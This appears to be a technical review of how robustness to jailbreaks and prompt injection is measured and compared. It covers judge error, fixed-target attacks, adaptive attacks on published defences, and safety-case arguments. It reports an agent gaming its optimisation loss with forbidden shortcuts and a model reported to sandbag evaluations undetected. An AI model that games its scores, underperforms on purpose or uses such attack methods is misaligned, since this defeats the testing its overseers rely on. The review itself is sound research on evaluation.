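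Monteuuis and colleagues' conclusion that a single verdict overstates success is only partly right, because requiring unanimous verdicts is a harsh test when verdicts are random. If a judge flags a clearly harmful response 90% of the time, the chance that it flags the response ten times in a row is only 35%. The unanimous rate also greatly understates the success of an attacker who needs only one harmful answer. A prompt that works on half of all attempts has a 99.9% chance of working at least once in ten attempts and a 0.1% chance of working all ten times.

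Papers don't always test the attack methods they compare under the same conditions. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* describes a study that allowed its own method 392 attempts per request but scored GCG on a single output. Part of that method's advantage must have come from the extra attempts.

In *The Great Pretender*, asking the same judge ten times did not change the ranking of the attacks, with PAIR first, TAP second and BoN third. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human labels moved BoN from first place to last. These results are compatible because repeated judging reduces a judge's random errors but not its systematic ones. Neither result settles how GCG compares with REINFORCE, because Monteuuis and colleagues did not test any gradient-based attacks.

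Setting the target model's temperature to zero does not always remove randomness either. Monteuuis and colleagues sent each of 20 harmless prompts ten times to two commercial models at temperature zero. The answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A benchmark score based on a single answer from a commercial service may therefore depend on chance, even at temperature zero.

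Measured ASR also varies with the choice of judge and the attack's code. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) held the attacks and model outputs fixed and found that evaluators disagreed in 22 of 25 attack categories. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox that standardizes 13 judges, reports that fixing implementation problems alone improved ASR by up to 28%. These differences are as large as many of the gains that papers attribute to a better objective.

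### Scoring without a judge

Because of these problems, some researchers argue for goals that they can measure exactly. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, argue that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable judging sometimes prevent fair comparisons of attacks and defences. An overlapping group led by Schwinn proposes a remedy in the title of its 2025 paper, *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*.

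With a fixed target, a program can compute the exact probability of the target output, so two laboratories with the same model and prompt should get the same number, apart from small differences in arithmetic. A search can't raise this number by exploiting a judge's errors, because no judge is involved.

*Claudini* takes this approach furthest. To compare optimizers, the researchers reduced existing attacks to token forcing, or making a model output a given string. They removed judges, fluency terms, penalties for refusals and special treatment of the first token. Each attack had to produce a string of ten random tokens using 15 input tokens and no other text, and every method got equal compute. Random strings have no meaning for an attack to exploit, so a low loss must come from good optimization or a loophole in the test.

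The comparison covered five models. Default GCG came eighth of 33 entries, with an average loss of 4.43, and the best published method reached 3.23. Automatically tuning GCG's settings lowered its loss to 3.26, about level with the best untuned method. The common practice of comparing new attacks with default GCG can therefore make them look more original than they are. The best methods written by AI agents averaged 1.85, although on Llama-2 they did no better than default GCG.

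The improvements carried over to a practical test of prompt injection. The attacker had to make Meta-SecAlign-70B output a specified word, so the test needed no judge. This model is a larger version of the 8B model that Yang and colleagues attacked. Agent-written methods developed on random strings and unrelated models succeeded on all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best tuned version of an existing method.

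Scoring errors are a good argument for fixed targets in research on optimizers. Without a fixed target, a researcher who changes the optimizer and sees a higher attack success rate can't tell whether the search improved or the judge made more mistakes.

### What an exact score leaves out

The same experiment also shows what token forcing cannot measure. These are the results for four methods in the random-string test, where a lower loss is better:

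| Method | Average loss | Place among 33 | What the test removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 4.43 | 8th | Nothing |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues' random search | 12.33 | 27th | The template, starting suffixes, focus on one token, and judge |
| REINFORCE with GCG | 15.97 | 31st | The judge and the selected mix of responses |
| COLD-Attack | 17.77 | 33rd | Terms for fluency and against refusal |

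(The paper prints REINFORCE's average as 15.73, the same as the row above it, but its results on the five models average 15.97.)

REINFORCE is one of the worst attacks in this table, but it beat GCG on every model that Geisler and colleagues tested. Random search, with its templates and starting suffixes, reached 100% on several models. The test removed the parts that made these attacks work. REINFORCE received the share of tokens that matched the random string as its reward, instead of a harm score. Sampled responses almost never match any of those tokens, and when every response scores zero, all of REINFORCE's weights are zero and its gradient vanishes. *Claudini* warns that a low rank doesn't make a method weak, because the method may rely on mechanisms that have no role in this setting.

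Agents can also exploit exact scores. In one Claudini run, an agent began to lower its training loss by lengthening the suffix beyond the limit, trying many random seeds, and starting from the best suffix of an earlier run. None of this helped on held-out requests. Another agent, running GPT-5.5, found it could start the search from an input that already contained the target string. That version had the lowest held-out loss of all the agents' methods on its test model, but it did worse on prompt injection than tuned versions of existing methods. The loss was measured accurately and without a judge, but a low loss was no longer evidence of a good attack.

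For jailbreaks, keeping a fixed target removes the judge from the search, but a judge still has to decide whether the final response is harmful. GCG's AUROC of 0.64 is also poor, and the 45% accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B came from plain requests with no attack. The only way to avoid judging is to report the probability of the prefix, which does not measure harm.

A more precise value for the default prefix's probability also would not have shown that the prefix understates vulnerability far more on Llama-3 than on Llama-2. Judge errors are easier to deal with, because people can read the responses. Nasr and colleagues, for example, checked their successful attacks by hand.

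### Matching the target to the question

Token forcing is better than a harm score for comparing optimizers, because a harm score reflects the judge's behaviour as well as the quality of the search. It is also the right choice when the failure is itself a specific output, such as a wrong verdict from a message filter or a command that a program would execute.

A search that tests whether a model will help with a harmful request should reward harmful responses of any form, and people should check the results. An unreliable automated judge is still useful for guiding the search, because its errors there mostly waste effort. Those errors become a serious problem when the same judge also decides the reported score. People should label the flagged responses to catch false successes, and a random sample of the unflagged ones to estimate $m$.

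The most important comparison here, between GCG and REINFORCE, would need relatively few human labels. Labeling one new response from each method for each of 200 requests would take 400 labels, about 6% of the number collected for *A Coin Flip for Safety*. If the true rates were near the reported 35% and 73%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 9 percentage points, which is small enough to tell whether most of REINFORCE's 38-point lead is real.

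Prompt injection falls between these cases. Testers can easily verify whether a model printed one set word, and a success proves that hidden text can control the output. A failed search is weaker evidence, since the model might resist printing an odd word and still obey a hidden instruction that looks like part of its normal work. Testers can reduce this problem and keep the exact check by using many different instructions, each with an outcome that a program can verify.

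## What follows for robustness tests and comparisons of defences

A developer choosing between two models, or deciding whether to add a defence, mainly needs to know which option is less vulnerable. An equal shortfall on every model leaves their ranking intact, but an uneven one can reverse it. Write $S$ for a model's shortfall, $V - M$. If model A is more vulnerable than model B, the test ranks them the wrong way round whenever

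$$S_A - S_B \;>\; V_A - V_B$$

A small difference in shortfall can therefore reverse a close comparison, and a large one can reverse almost any.

### A model trained against the test

*HarmBench* (2024) provides a clear example in R2D2, its model trained to resist GCG. During training, GCG was used to keep improving a pool of 180 attack prompts against the current model. The model was trained to make GCG's target phrase less likely after those prompts and a stock refusal more likely. The training did not address other kinds of attack prompts.

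The table gives success rates over all of HarmBench's text requests. Zephyr is a similar model without this training. PAIR and TAP use a language model to rewrite the whole prompt.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 65.8% | 14.2% | 0.8% |
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
| AutoDAN (genetic) | 75.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% |
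| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% |

Llama 2 fails about six times as often as R2D2 under GCG, but less than a sixth as often under TAP. R2D2's training reduced GCG's success rate by 64 percentage points relative to Zephyr, but reduced TAP's by less than 6.

The fixed target can't fully explain why GCG does poorly on R2D2. AutoDAN's readable prompts are optimized for the same kind of target, but they too succeed more often on R2D2 than on Llama 2. Plain requests also work better on R2D2 than GCG does. R2D2 probably learned to refuse requests that contain a string of odd tokens, so adding one makes a request less likely to succeed. Since GCG does worse than no attack, its low success rate is poor evidence that R2D2 is robust.

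Averaging over attacks doesn't solve the problem. R2D2 ranked as the third most robust open model by average attack success rate, but seven of the 16 attacks in that average were GCG variants or similar token searches, so a different mix could have changed its rank.

Both rankings may also misrepresent how vulnerable the models are. Andriushchenko and colleagues designed templates by hand for each model and reached a 100% attack success rate on both R2D2 and Llama 2, though on only 50 requests from another benchmark. The two models may be equally vulnerable to a determined attacker and differ only in which ready-made attacks they stop.

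### Circuit breakers under successive attacks

Researchers have run a longer series of tests on circuit breakers. For each of Geisler and colleagues' GCG attacks on Llama 3 8B, the last column gives the success rate with the defence divided by the rate without it.

| Objective | Llama 3 8B | With circuit breakers | Share of success remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default affirmative prefix | 35% | 2% | 6% |
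| AdvPrefix | 70% | 14% | 20% |
| REINFORCE | 73% | 23% | 32% |
| REINFORCE starting from AdvPrefix | 81% | 48% | 59% |

A developer who ran only the default attack would find that circuit breakers reduce its success by 94%, but they reduce the success of the strongest attack here by only 41%.

In percentage points, however, the shortfall is the same for both models. Moving from the weakest attack to the strongest adds 46 points on each, so the defence's benefit is 33 points under either attack. The results for these four attacks show that the default prefix badly understates the defended model's vulnerability, but not that it understates the undefended model's by less.

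When REINFORCE started instead from the undefended model's harmful responses, its 50% success rate covered only the requests that had produced those responses. The undefended model's rate on that subset is 100% by construction, so the 50% is best compared with the 59% in the last column. The paper's abstract describes a rise from 2% to 50%, but the 2% covers all requests and the 50% covers only the subset. Over all requests, the rate rose from 2% to 48%.

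These attacks were not fully tailored to the defence, because Geisler and colleagues chose the AdvPrefix targets for the undefended model. However, the defended model often stuttered late in its responses, so some successes may be of little use to an attacker.

Nasr and colleagues later reached 100% against circuit breakers with reinforcement learning. If that figure measured the same thing, the shortfall would be clearly uneven. The default prefix would have missed 98 points on the defended model and at most 65 on the undefended one. But the two studies differ in almost every respect:

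| | Geisler and colleagues | Nasr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts allowed | The request plus a 20-token suffix | Free text from an attacker model |
| Knowledge of the defence | None built into the attack | The attacker model read the method section of the defence's paper |
| Attempts per request | One final prompt, one response | 32 sessions of five attempts, with the best attempt in each session counting |
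| Objective | Prefix likelihood or harm score | Likelihood of a target text plus a harm score |

The number of attempts alone could produce a very large gap in success rates. If each of 160 attempts had an independent 2% chance of success, at least one would succeed 96% of the time. The jump from 48% to 100% is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the objective, especially as the reinforcement-learning attack still used a fixed target for part of its score.

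Another result supports the same conclusion, but with an attack that alters the vectors representing the prompt, not its text. *Revisiting JBShield* reports that Schwinn and Geisler reached a 100% attack success rate on both released circuit-breaker models after making three changes to an attack of this kind from the defence's own evaluation.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, including circuit breakers. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. For each defence, the researchers picked the attack they thought most likely to work. The options were reinforcement learning, gradient search, human attackers, and an evolutionary search in which a language model uses feedback to rewrite earlier attempts.

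Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Reinforcement learning succeeded on 98% of requests against RPO, a defensive prompt, and on every case tested against StruQ. The stored attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, while the evolutionary search reached 96%. PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions, did better than most but failed 71% of the time.

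Seven of the defences can wrap around any model, so the researchers could compare AgentDojo's stored attack with the evolutionary search on several models. They used a subset of 80 AgentDojo cases. Two of the models gave these success rates:

| Defence | Llama-3.3 70B, stored | Llama-3.3 70B, search | GPT-5 Mini, stored | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
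| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 25% | 100% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 31% | 94% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 1% | 61% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 35% | 99% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 33% | 82% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 23% | 95% | 0% | 71% |

On GPT-5 Mini the stored attack never worked, even with no defence, so it can't be used to compare the defences. On Llama-3.3, Model Armor did about as well as no defence under the stored attack, and worse than MELON. Under the search, Model Armor did better than MELON and was second only to PIGuard. The 10-point gap between MELON and Model Armor under the stored attack could be chance with so few cases, but the 13-point gap under the search is harder to dismiss as chance.

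(Protect AI appears to make GPT-5 Mini more vulnerable. The researchers left out some cases for that filter, and separate runs of the search vary a lot, so the difference probably isn't real.)

The MELON results also help to separate the effect of searching from the effect of knowing the defence. On Llama-3.3, the stored attack succeeded 23% of the time. The search succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of MELON and 95% with the details, so most of the increase came from searching.

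The search could use up to 800 queries per case, but where it succeeded, it took a median of between 13 and 110 queries to reach the first success, depending on the model and defence. This is strong evidence against relying on stored prompts.

The study provides much less evidence about fixed targets. In ten of the 12 tests, the attacker wanted one specified action or answer, such as sending a particular email, so using that goal as a fixed target lost nothing. Only the tests of RPO and circuit breakers involved jailbreaks, where many different responses would count as harmful. A fixed target was good enough against RPO, where the researchers also ran GCG with its ordinary loss and succeeded 96% of the time, two percentage points less than with reinforcement learning.

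The 12 defences were also not a random sample. The researchers left out "plan-then-execute" systems, which decide what actions to take before reading any untrusted text. An injected instruction arrives too late to change the plan, so the attack would certainly have failed in most of the chosen cases. These systems suit only some tasks, because an agent often needs to read such text before deciding what to do.

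### People and automated search

In Nasr and colleagues' competition, more than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes. On 29 scenarios, the participants and the evolutionary search attacked the same combination of task, model and defence. At least one participant succeeded on every scenario, while the search succeeded on 69% of them within 800 queries.

The collective figure gives people a large advantage because it counts a scenario as broken if anyone broke it. Up to several hundred people tried each scenario independently, whereas the search ran only once. The researchers expect that restarting the search would improve its results considerably.

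Individuals' success rates were much closer to the search's. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Even this comparison is rough, because people put more effort into some scenarios than others.

The competition is useful for finding model failures, but its success rates are a poor basis for ranking defences. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. A filter is very unlikely to make the same prompts more successful, so the difference must come mostly from who took part and what they submitted. Participants also didn't know whether they faced a defence, or which one, so their failed attacks are weaker evidence that a defence works than an informed attacker's would be.

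### When adapting makes an attack worse

Researchers working on image classifiers had already learned that a failed attack does not prove a model is robust. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described defences that obfuscated gradients, which made the gradients useless to an attacker even though images that fooled the classifier still existed. Two years later, Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a standard set of varied attacks that need no manual tuning. Running them together reduces the risk of mistaking one optimizer's failure for robustness.

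Google found something similar in language models when it tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0 against three automated attacks (*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, 2025). The researchers developed attack prompts on the undefended model and tried them on each defence, then ran the attacks again to develop new prompts with the defence in place. The adapted attack did at least as well as the original in 16 of the 24 combinations. It did worse in the other eight, perhaps because the defence gave the search less useful feedback without removing the vulnerability. Testers should therefore run both versions and report the more successful one for each defence.

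Adapting the attack also reversed which of two defences looked stronger. One defence adds examples of prompt injections to the model's instructions, and the other, Spotlighting, marks the text that the model shouldn't trust. Prompts that TAP had developed on the undefended model succeeded 67.6% of the time against the added examples and 75.2% against Spotlighting. When TAP attacked each defence directly, the rates rose to 98.4% and 82.2%. TAP targeted the same function call throughout, so a change of target can't explain the reversal.

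The researchers then trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks. A stored set of 1,799 attack prompts, which had worked on Gemini 2.0 92% of the time, now worked 18% of the time. Adaptive attacks gave a very different picture, particularly in a scenario where the attacker tries to leak a passport number through a calendar event:

| Adaptive attack on the calendar scenario | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
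|---|---|---|
| Beam Search (adds random tokens) | 98.6% | 0% |
| Actor-Critic (rewrites in ordinary language) | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| TAP (rewrites in ordinary language) | 100% | 94.6% |

The stored prompts covered other tools and types of data, so the 18% isn't directly comparable with these figures. All three attacks in the table aim at the same function call. A tester who used only Beam Search, the attack closest to GCG, would have declared the model completely robust. Beam Search failed because it searched the wrong kind of prompts, even though its target was right.

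### Re-evaluations from 2026 and defences that held

JBShield flags a prompt only if it finds two strong signals inside the model, one that the request is harmful and one that it is a jailbreak. Its designers reported a 0% attack success rate on Llama-3-8B against a version of GCG that weakened the harm signal and strengthened the jailbreak signal. Since a prompt escapes detection if either signal is weak, strengthening one of them can't help the attacker. *Revisiting JBShield* stopped strengthening the jailbreak signal, kept the harm signal low, and added a term that suppresses the model's internal tendency to refuse. This attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five configurations, and 53.4% at best.

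Yet JBShield still looks strong when tested with ready-made attacks. In the survey by Mia and colleagues, which came out about four months later and used a different set-up, these attacks succeeded only 3.56% of the time on average.

*Revisiting JBShield* also proposes a replacement, RTV, which checks the refusal signal at several layers and positions in the model. RTV's designers attacked it with full knowledge of how it works, and their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. This is a good result, but the same people designed the defence and the attack, as was also true of JBShield.

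Google's most successful defence was a warning, placed after the untrusted text, not to reveal the user's private information. Adaptive TAP succeeded against this warning 10.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% of the time on the specially trained Gemini 2.5. These figures cover only the calendar scenario. The warning may also stop the model from sharing information when the user wants it to.

In Nasr and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.3, PIGuard was the most resistant defence, but it similarly reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the model completed, from 57% to 31%. A robustness figure means little without this completion rate, because a system that refused everything would be perfectly robust.

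Some models resist nearly all ready-made attacks and fail badly against a few. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 attacks on 10 models. On GPT-OSS-120B, the average success rate was 9.13%, and half the attacks never worked. But one attack succeeded 82% of the time and another 51.1%. A tester who picked three of the 30 attacks at random would miss both of these about 81% of the time, and one who picked ten would miss both about 44% of the time.

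### What a robustness test should report

The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that published results don't support a universal ranking of defences, because each paper assumes different access and budgets. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that success rates can be compared only if they estimate the same quantity and each measures it accurately. Readers can check this only if the report includes the attack's goal and budget.

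A report on a robustness test should include the exact quantity the search optimized, the prompts it could use, and the outcome that counted as a success. If the search had a fixed target, the report should also include how often the model produced that target, which helps to distinguish a target gap from a search gap.

A single success rate depends on when the search stopped. Against GPT-5 Mini defended by MELON, Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded 71% of the time, and half of those successes took 110 queries or more. A tester with a limit of 110 queries would have reported about 36%. Plotting success against queries and computing time would show whether the rate was still rising when the search stopped.

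The curve should include plain requests repeated the same number of times. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses from Llama 2 7B to each of 160 unmodified requests, using a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. Many elaborate jailbreaks had scored below 60% on that model with a similar number of attempts. However, some of the supposedly harmful requests were innocuous. Of the ten in the political activities category, they judged that only one clearly violated OpenAI's policy. The report should therefore also explain how testers chose the requests.

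A report of an adaptive attack should state what the attackers knew, how many versions they tried, and how much time or computation they used, because "adaptive" could mean an afternoon's work or several months'. Automated attack design makes this effort easier to record. In *Claudini*, each AI agent had 100 experiments to improve an attack on OpenAI's message screen. Two independent runs produced quite different algorithms, with success rates of 75% and 80%. *Claudini* proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum standard for testing a defence. The search still depends on good starting material. On a separate task, an agent given only GCG ended with a loss of 2.12, while the same agent given a library of 33 attacks ended with 0.12.

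If researchers couldn't adapt an attack to a defence, they should say so in their report. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) does this for one defence that its researchers couldn't attack adaptively within their budget. For every other defence, it gives results only from an attacker who knows which defence they are attacking.

Evaluators should check a sample of the judge's verdicts separately for each model and each attack, since overall accuracy can hide errors that favour one over another. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each fail 50% of the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both. For one model, the judge catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones, so the measured failure rate is 60%. For the other, those figures are 76% and 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. The models appear 14 points apart although they are equally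 vulnerable.

**Failures.** Most reports count failed attacks without saying how they failed, though the reason determines what to test next:

| What happened | What it suggests | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The attack also fails on the undefended model | It can't measure the defence's benefit | Use an attack that works without the defence |
| The target output never becomes likely | The search may be too weak, or the target unsuited to the model | Start from an easier version of the problem, or change the target |
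| The target output appears but the response is harmless | The target is a poor proxy for harm | Reward any harmful response |
| A prompt developed without the defence beats the adapted attack | The defence may be hiding useful feedback | Keep the transferred prompt and try a different optimizer |
| A filter blocks the prompt | The model behind the filter hasn't been tested | Report the filter and the model separately |

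The last row matters when a developer plans to change the model behind a filter. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) treats an attack's success rate against such a system as the share of requests that get past the filter multiplied by the share of those that the model answers harmfully. If 60% get past and the model answers 30% of those, the attack succeeds 18% of the time. If the filter stayed the same but the new model answered 80%, the attack would succeed 48% of the time. The paper also tests whether filters generally reverse the ranking of attacks, and its results on two more models didn't support the idea. An attack's ranking depends on both the filter and the model, so a developer who replaces either needs to run the comparison again.

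## Worst-case claims and attack baselines in safety cases

A developer deciding whether to release a system needs an argument that its risk is below an absolute limit. A ranking of models or defences can't provide this, because even the least vulnerable option may be too easy to misuse. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which takes its definition from a British defence standard, describes two forms for misuse. The developer can argue that the model lacks the skills to help with serious harm (an inability case) or, if it has those skills, that safeguards keep people from misusing them (a control case).

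Failed attacks matter mainly in a control case. What they show depends on the attack baseline, which is the set of attacks, budgets and access levels the developer tests against.

### A control case, step by step

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a control case for a hypothetical AI assistant that people can use only through the developer's interface. It follows the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which recommend five steps. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence, plans regular re-testing, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are enough.

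The main claim in the example is that the assistant does not raise the expected harm from one class of misuse above a threshold. The people of concern are novices with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The safeguards include refusal training, classifiers that screen requests and responses, identity checks, account bans, and daily retraining on newly found jailbreaks.

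Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent what a novice would need to ask. A red team tries to get answers to them. Its members can reword or split up requests, start with the easiest ones, and use any jailbreak they can find online or buy. The developer grades each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the answer from the same model without safeguards). An answer can earn full marks whatever its wording, so this test has no fixed target. The test produces a curve for each member, showing how many requests they got fulfilled against how long they spent evading the safeguards.

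When the system would have banned a red team member, the developer tells them and adds a time penalty instead, because real bans would interrupt the red team and make the results erratic. The developer bases the size of the penalty on a separate team's measurement of how long it takes to get past the identity checks with a new account.

The next step turns time into risk. Let $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ be the chance that a novice succeeds after time $t$ with an assistant that has no safeguards, and $p_{\text{post}}(t)$ the chance with safeguards. If a novice makes $Q$ requests per day, and evading the safeguards for $r$ requests takes an extra time $E(r)$, then

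$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{pre}}(r/Q)$$

In this model, safeguards only delay a novice. They reduce risk because many people give up before they have enough answers. If there are $a$ attempts per year, each success causes damage $D$ on average, and $f(t)$ is the distribution of how long people persist, the yearly risk is

$$R_{\text{post}} = aD\int_0^\infty p_{\text{post}}(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

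The developer subtracts the risk that would exist with no assistant at all. (The paper's formula for that risk contains $p_{\text{pre}}$, but its definitions call for the chance of success without an assistant, so this is probably a misprint.)

The developer keeps testing after release, and promises to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month if the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold. Clymer and colleagues simulate the release of a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to reach the threshold, so a one-month response is fast enough.

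The safety case arranges all this as a tree of claims. The red-team results count as evidence only if four of those claims hold:

- The requests represent what novices would ask.
- The safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in the released system.
- Red-team members are on average more skilled than novices, and have enough resources and motivation.
- The model behaves the same way in the test as it does after release.

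To support the claim about the red team, the developer hires people with a record of evading safeguards, pays them for successes, and makes sure they hold no shares in the company. The developer also avoids training on the red team's prompts, except through the daily retraining that real attackers would also face. Otherwise the safeguards could become tailored to these testers, much as R2D2's training tailored it to GCG.

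The claim about the model's behaviour needs new evidence. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues based part of their argument on language models seeming unable to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors. A developer can therefore no longer rely on models lacking this ability, although the result doesn't show that the model would underperform deliberately without being prompted.

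### How a missed attack changes the estimate

An invented example shows how much a risk estimate depends on the red team. Suppose a novice needs 60 answers to have a 10% chance of success, and asks for two a day. Without safeguards, getting the answers takes 30 days. If novices make five attempts a year and 40% of those attempts last at least 30 days, the expected number of successes is $5 \times 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.2$ a year.

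The red team finds that evading the safeguards for 60 requests takes another 45 days. Only 10% of attempts last 75 days, so the estimate falls to 0.05 successes a year. But suppose the red team missed an attack that takes only five days. A novice who used it would finish in 35 days, and if 35% of attempts last that long, the true figure is 0.175. The developer's estimate is too low by a factor of 3.5, although every calculation after the red-teaming was correct. If the limit is 0.1 successes a year, the developer would release a system that exceeds it.

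A fixed-target search could cause this error if the developer used it instead of the red team, or if the red team relied on it heavily. It could also delay the response to a jailbreak after release, because the developer's month to repair it starts only when someone notices the problem. If a jailbreak circulated unnoticed for ten weeks, a repair one month later would miss the simulation's three-month deadline.

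### No attack, no cheap attack, or few successes

Clymer and colleagues' argument is about how much effort it takes to break the safeguards, so it doesn't require them to be unbreakable. Developers can make stronger or weaker claims about attacks, and a failed search for attacks supports each claim differently.

The strongest claim is that no successful attack exists, which a single verified success would refute. In the earlier notation, the claim is that $V$, the highest probability of harm that any allowed prompt can produce, is close to zero. A failed fixed-target search shows only that the prompt it returned did not produce a response judged harmful. To reach a conclusion about $V$, the developer would also need upper limits on the target gap, the search gap and the scoring error. None of the attack studies described so far provides such limits for a chat model. A mathematical proof covering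 every allowed prompt would be enough to support the claim, as would a design that rules out the harmful outcome, such as an agent that fixes its plan before it reads untrusted text.

A developer can instead claim that a successful attack costs at least a stated amount of time or money. An attacker will prefer the cheapest attack available, so if $c_a$ is the cost of succeeding with attack $a$, the claim is about

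$$c_{\min} = \min_a c_a$$

A failed search with budget $b$ suggests that $c_a$ is above $b$ for the attack tested. It sets no lower limit on $c_{\min}$, because an untested attack may take less effort. A successful attack does set an upper limit on $c_{\min}$. To base a claim about effort on failed searches, the developer must argue that no easier attack is within the attackers' reach.

This premise failed badly in Yang and colleagues' tests of prompt-injection defences. Ordinary GCG rarely beat SecAlign on Llama-3, and extra steps barely helped, but searches through saved copies of the defended models succeeded far more often. These tests used exactly the right target, so an effort claim can be wrong even when the target gap is zero. Clymer and colleagues support the premise by paying skilled people who can choose any attack, which makes it more plausible but doesn't prove it.

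The remaining option is to claim that attempts succeed less often than a stated rate. Of these claims, only this one can be supported by failed attempts alone, and only if the developer specifies which attempts the rate covers. Each failed fixed-target search is then one observation about searches of that kind. Applying the rate to real attacks also requires assuming that they resemble the tested ones.

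### What 300 failures prove

Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.00994$$

The tester can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the bound after $n$ failures is $3/n$. One success among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. A bound of one in 10,000 would require about 30,000 failures.

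Even a correct bound can be falsely reassuring. After 300 failed attempts, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is just under 1%, the rate at which 300 attempts would all fail only 5% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who makes another 300 attempts of the same kind has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, so the tester has not ruled out near-certain success.

The attempts must also be independent. If the 300 consist of 30 prompts with ten near-identical variants each, and the variants always succeed or fail together, the tester has made only 30 independent observations and the bound is 9.5%. The candidates in a GCG run can't count as separate attempts either, because each builds on the previously chosen candidate and the program generates no answer for most of them. When people search for jailbreaks, it is often right to count testers instead of prompts. If none of ten testers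 finds a jailbreak, the upper bound on the share of similar people who would find one is about 26%, however many prompts each tester sent.

The bound applies only to attempts drawn in the same way as the tested ones. For example, GCG failed on all 50 requests in Mia and colleagues' survey, which gives an upper bound of 5.8% on its success rate, yet AutoDAN succeeded on most of the same requests. The statistics were sound, but it would have been badly wrong to read the bound as a limit on the model's vulnerability. The bound didn't cover other GCG set-ups either, and Wu and colleagues found a much higher success rate with one of these on the same model.

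An attacker who adapts will concentrate on whatever works. Let $P_{\text{test}}$ be the distribution of prompts in the test and $P_{\text{att}}$ the distribution of prompts that the attacker sends, and let $H$ again be a prompt's probability of harm. If no prompt is more than $k$ times as likely to come from the attacker as from the tester, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{att}}}[H] \;\le\; k\,\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{test}}}[H]$$

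If the tested rate is below 1% and $k = 20$, the attacker's rate is below 20%. Once $k$ reaches 100, the inequality allows any rate. Suppose that one test prompt in a million always works and the others never do. A tester who draws 300 prompts will miss it 99.97% of the time and correctly report a rate below 1%. An attacker who has found that prompt sends nothing else, so $k$ is a million and every attempt succeeds.

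Larger tests can have low success rates too. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that 1.8 million attempts against 22 models produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. Every model proved vulnerable, even though the success rate was about 3.4%.

### Developers' stated baselines

Developers have begun to write arguments of this kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents its case on misalignment as numbered claims with supporting claims beneath them, including one that its threat modelling is sufficient. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. It covers risks during training rather than misuse by outsiders. Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described layers of protection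 from training to release, including sandboxes, alignment tests, safeguards that block misuse, and monitoring.

The documents that accompany individual models give more direct evidence about jailbreaks. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and ran new rounds of automated red-teaming with its latest internal attackers. Replaying a static attack set can confirm that old weaknesses are still fixed. The new attacks are more informative about unknown weaknesses, but the overview gives no budget, hours or number of attempts for them and doesn't specify whether their targets adapt. The summary in OpenAI's system card uses the same words to describe the tests.

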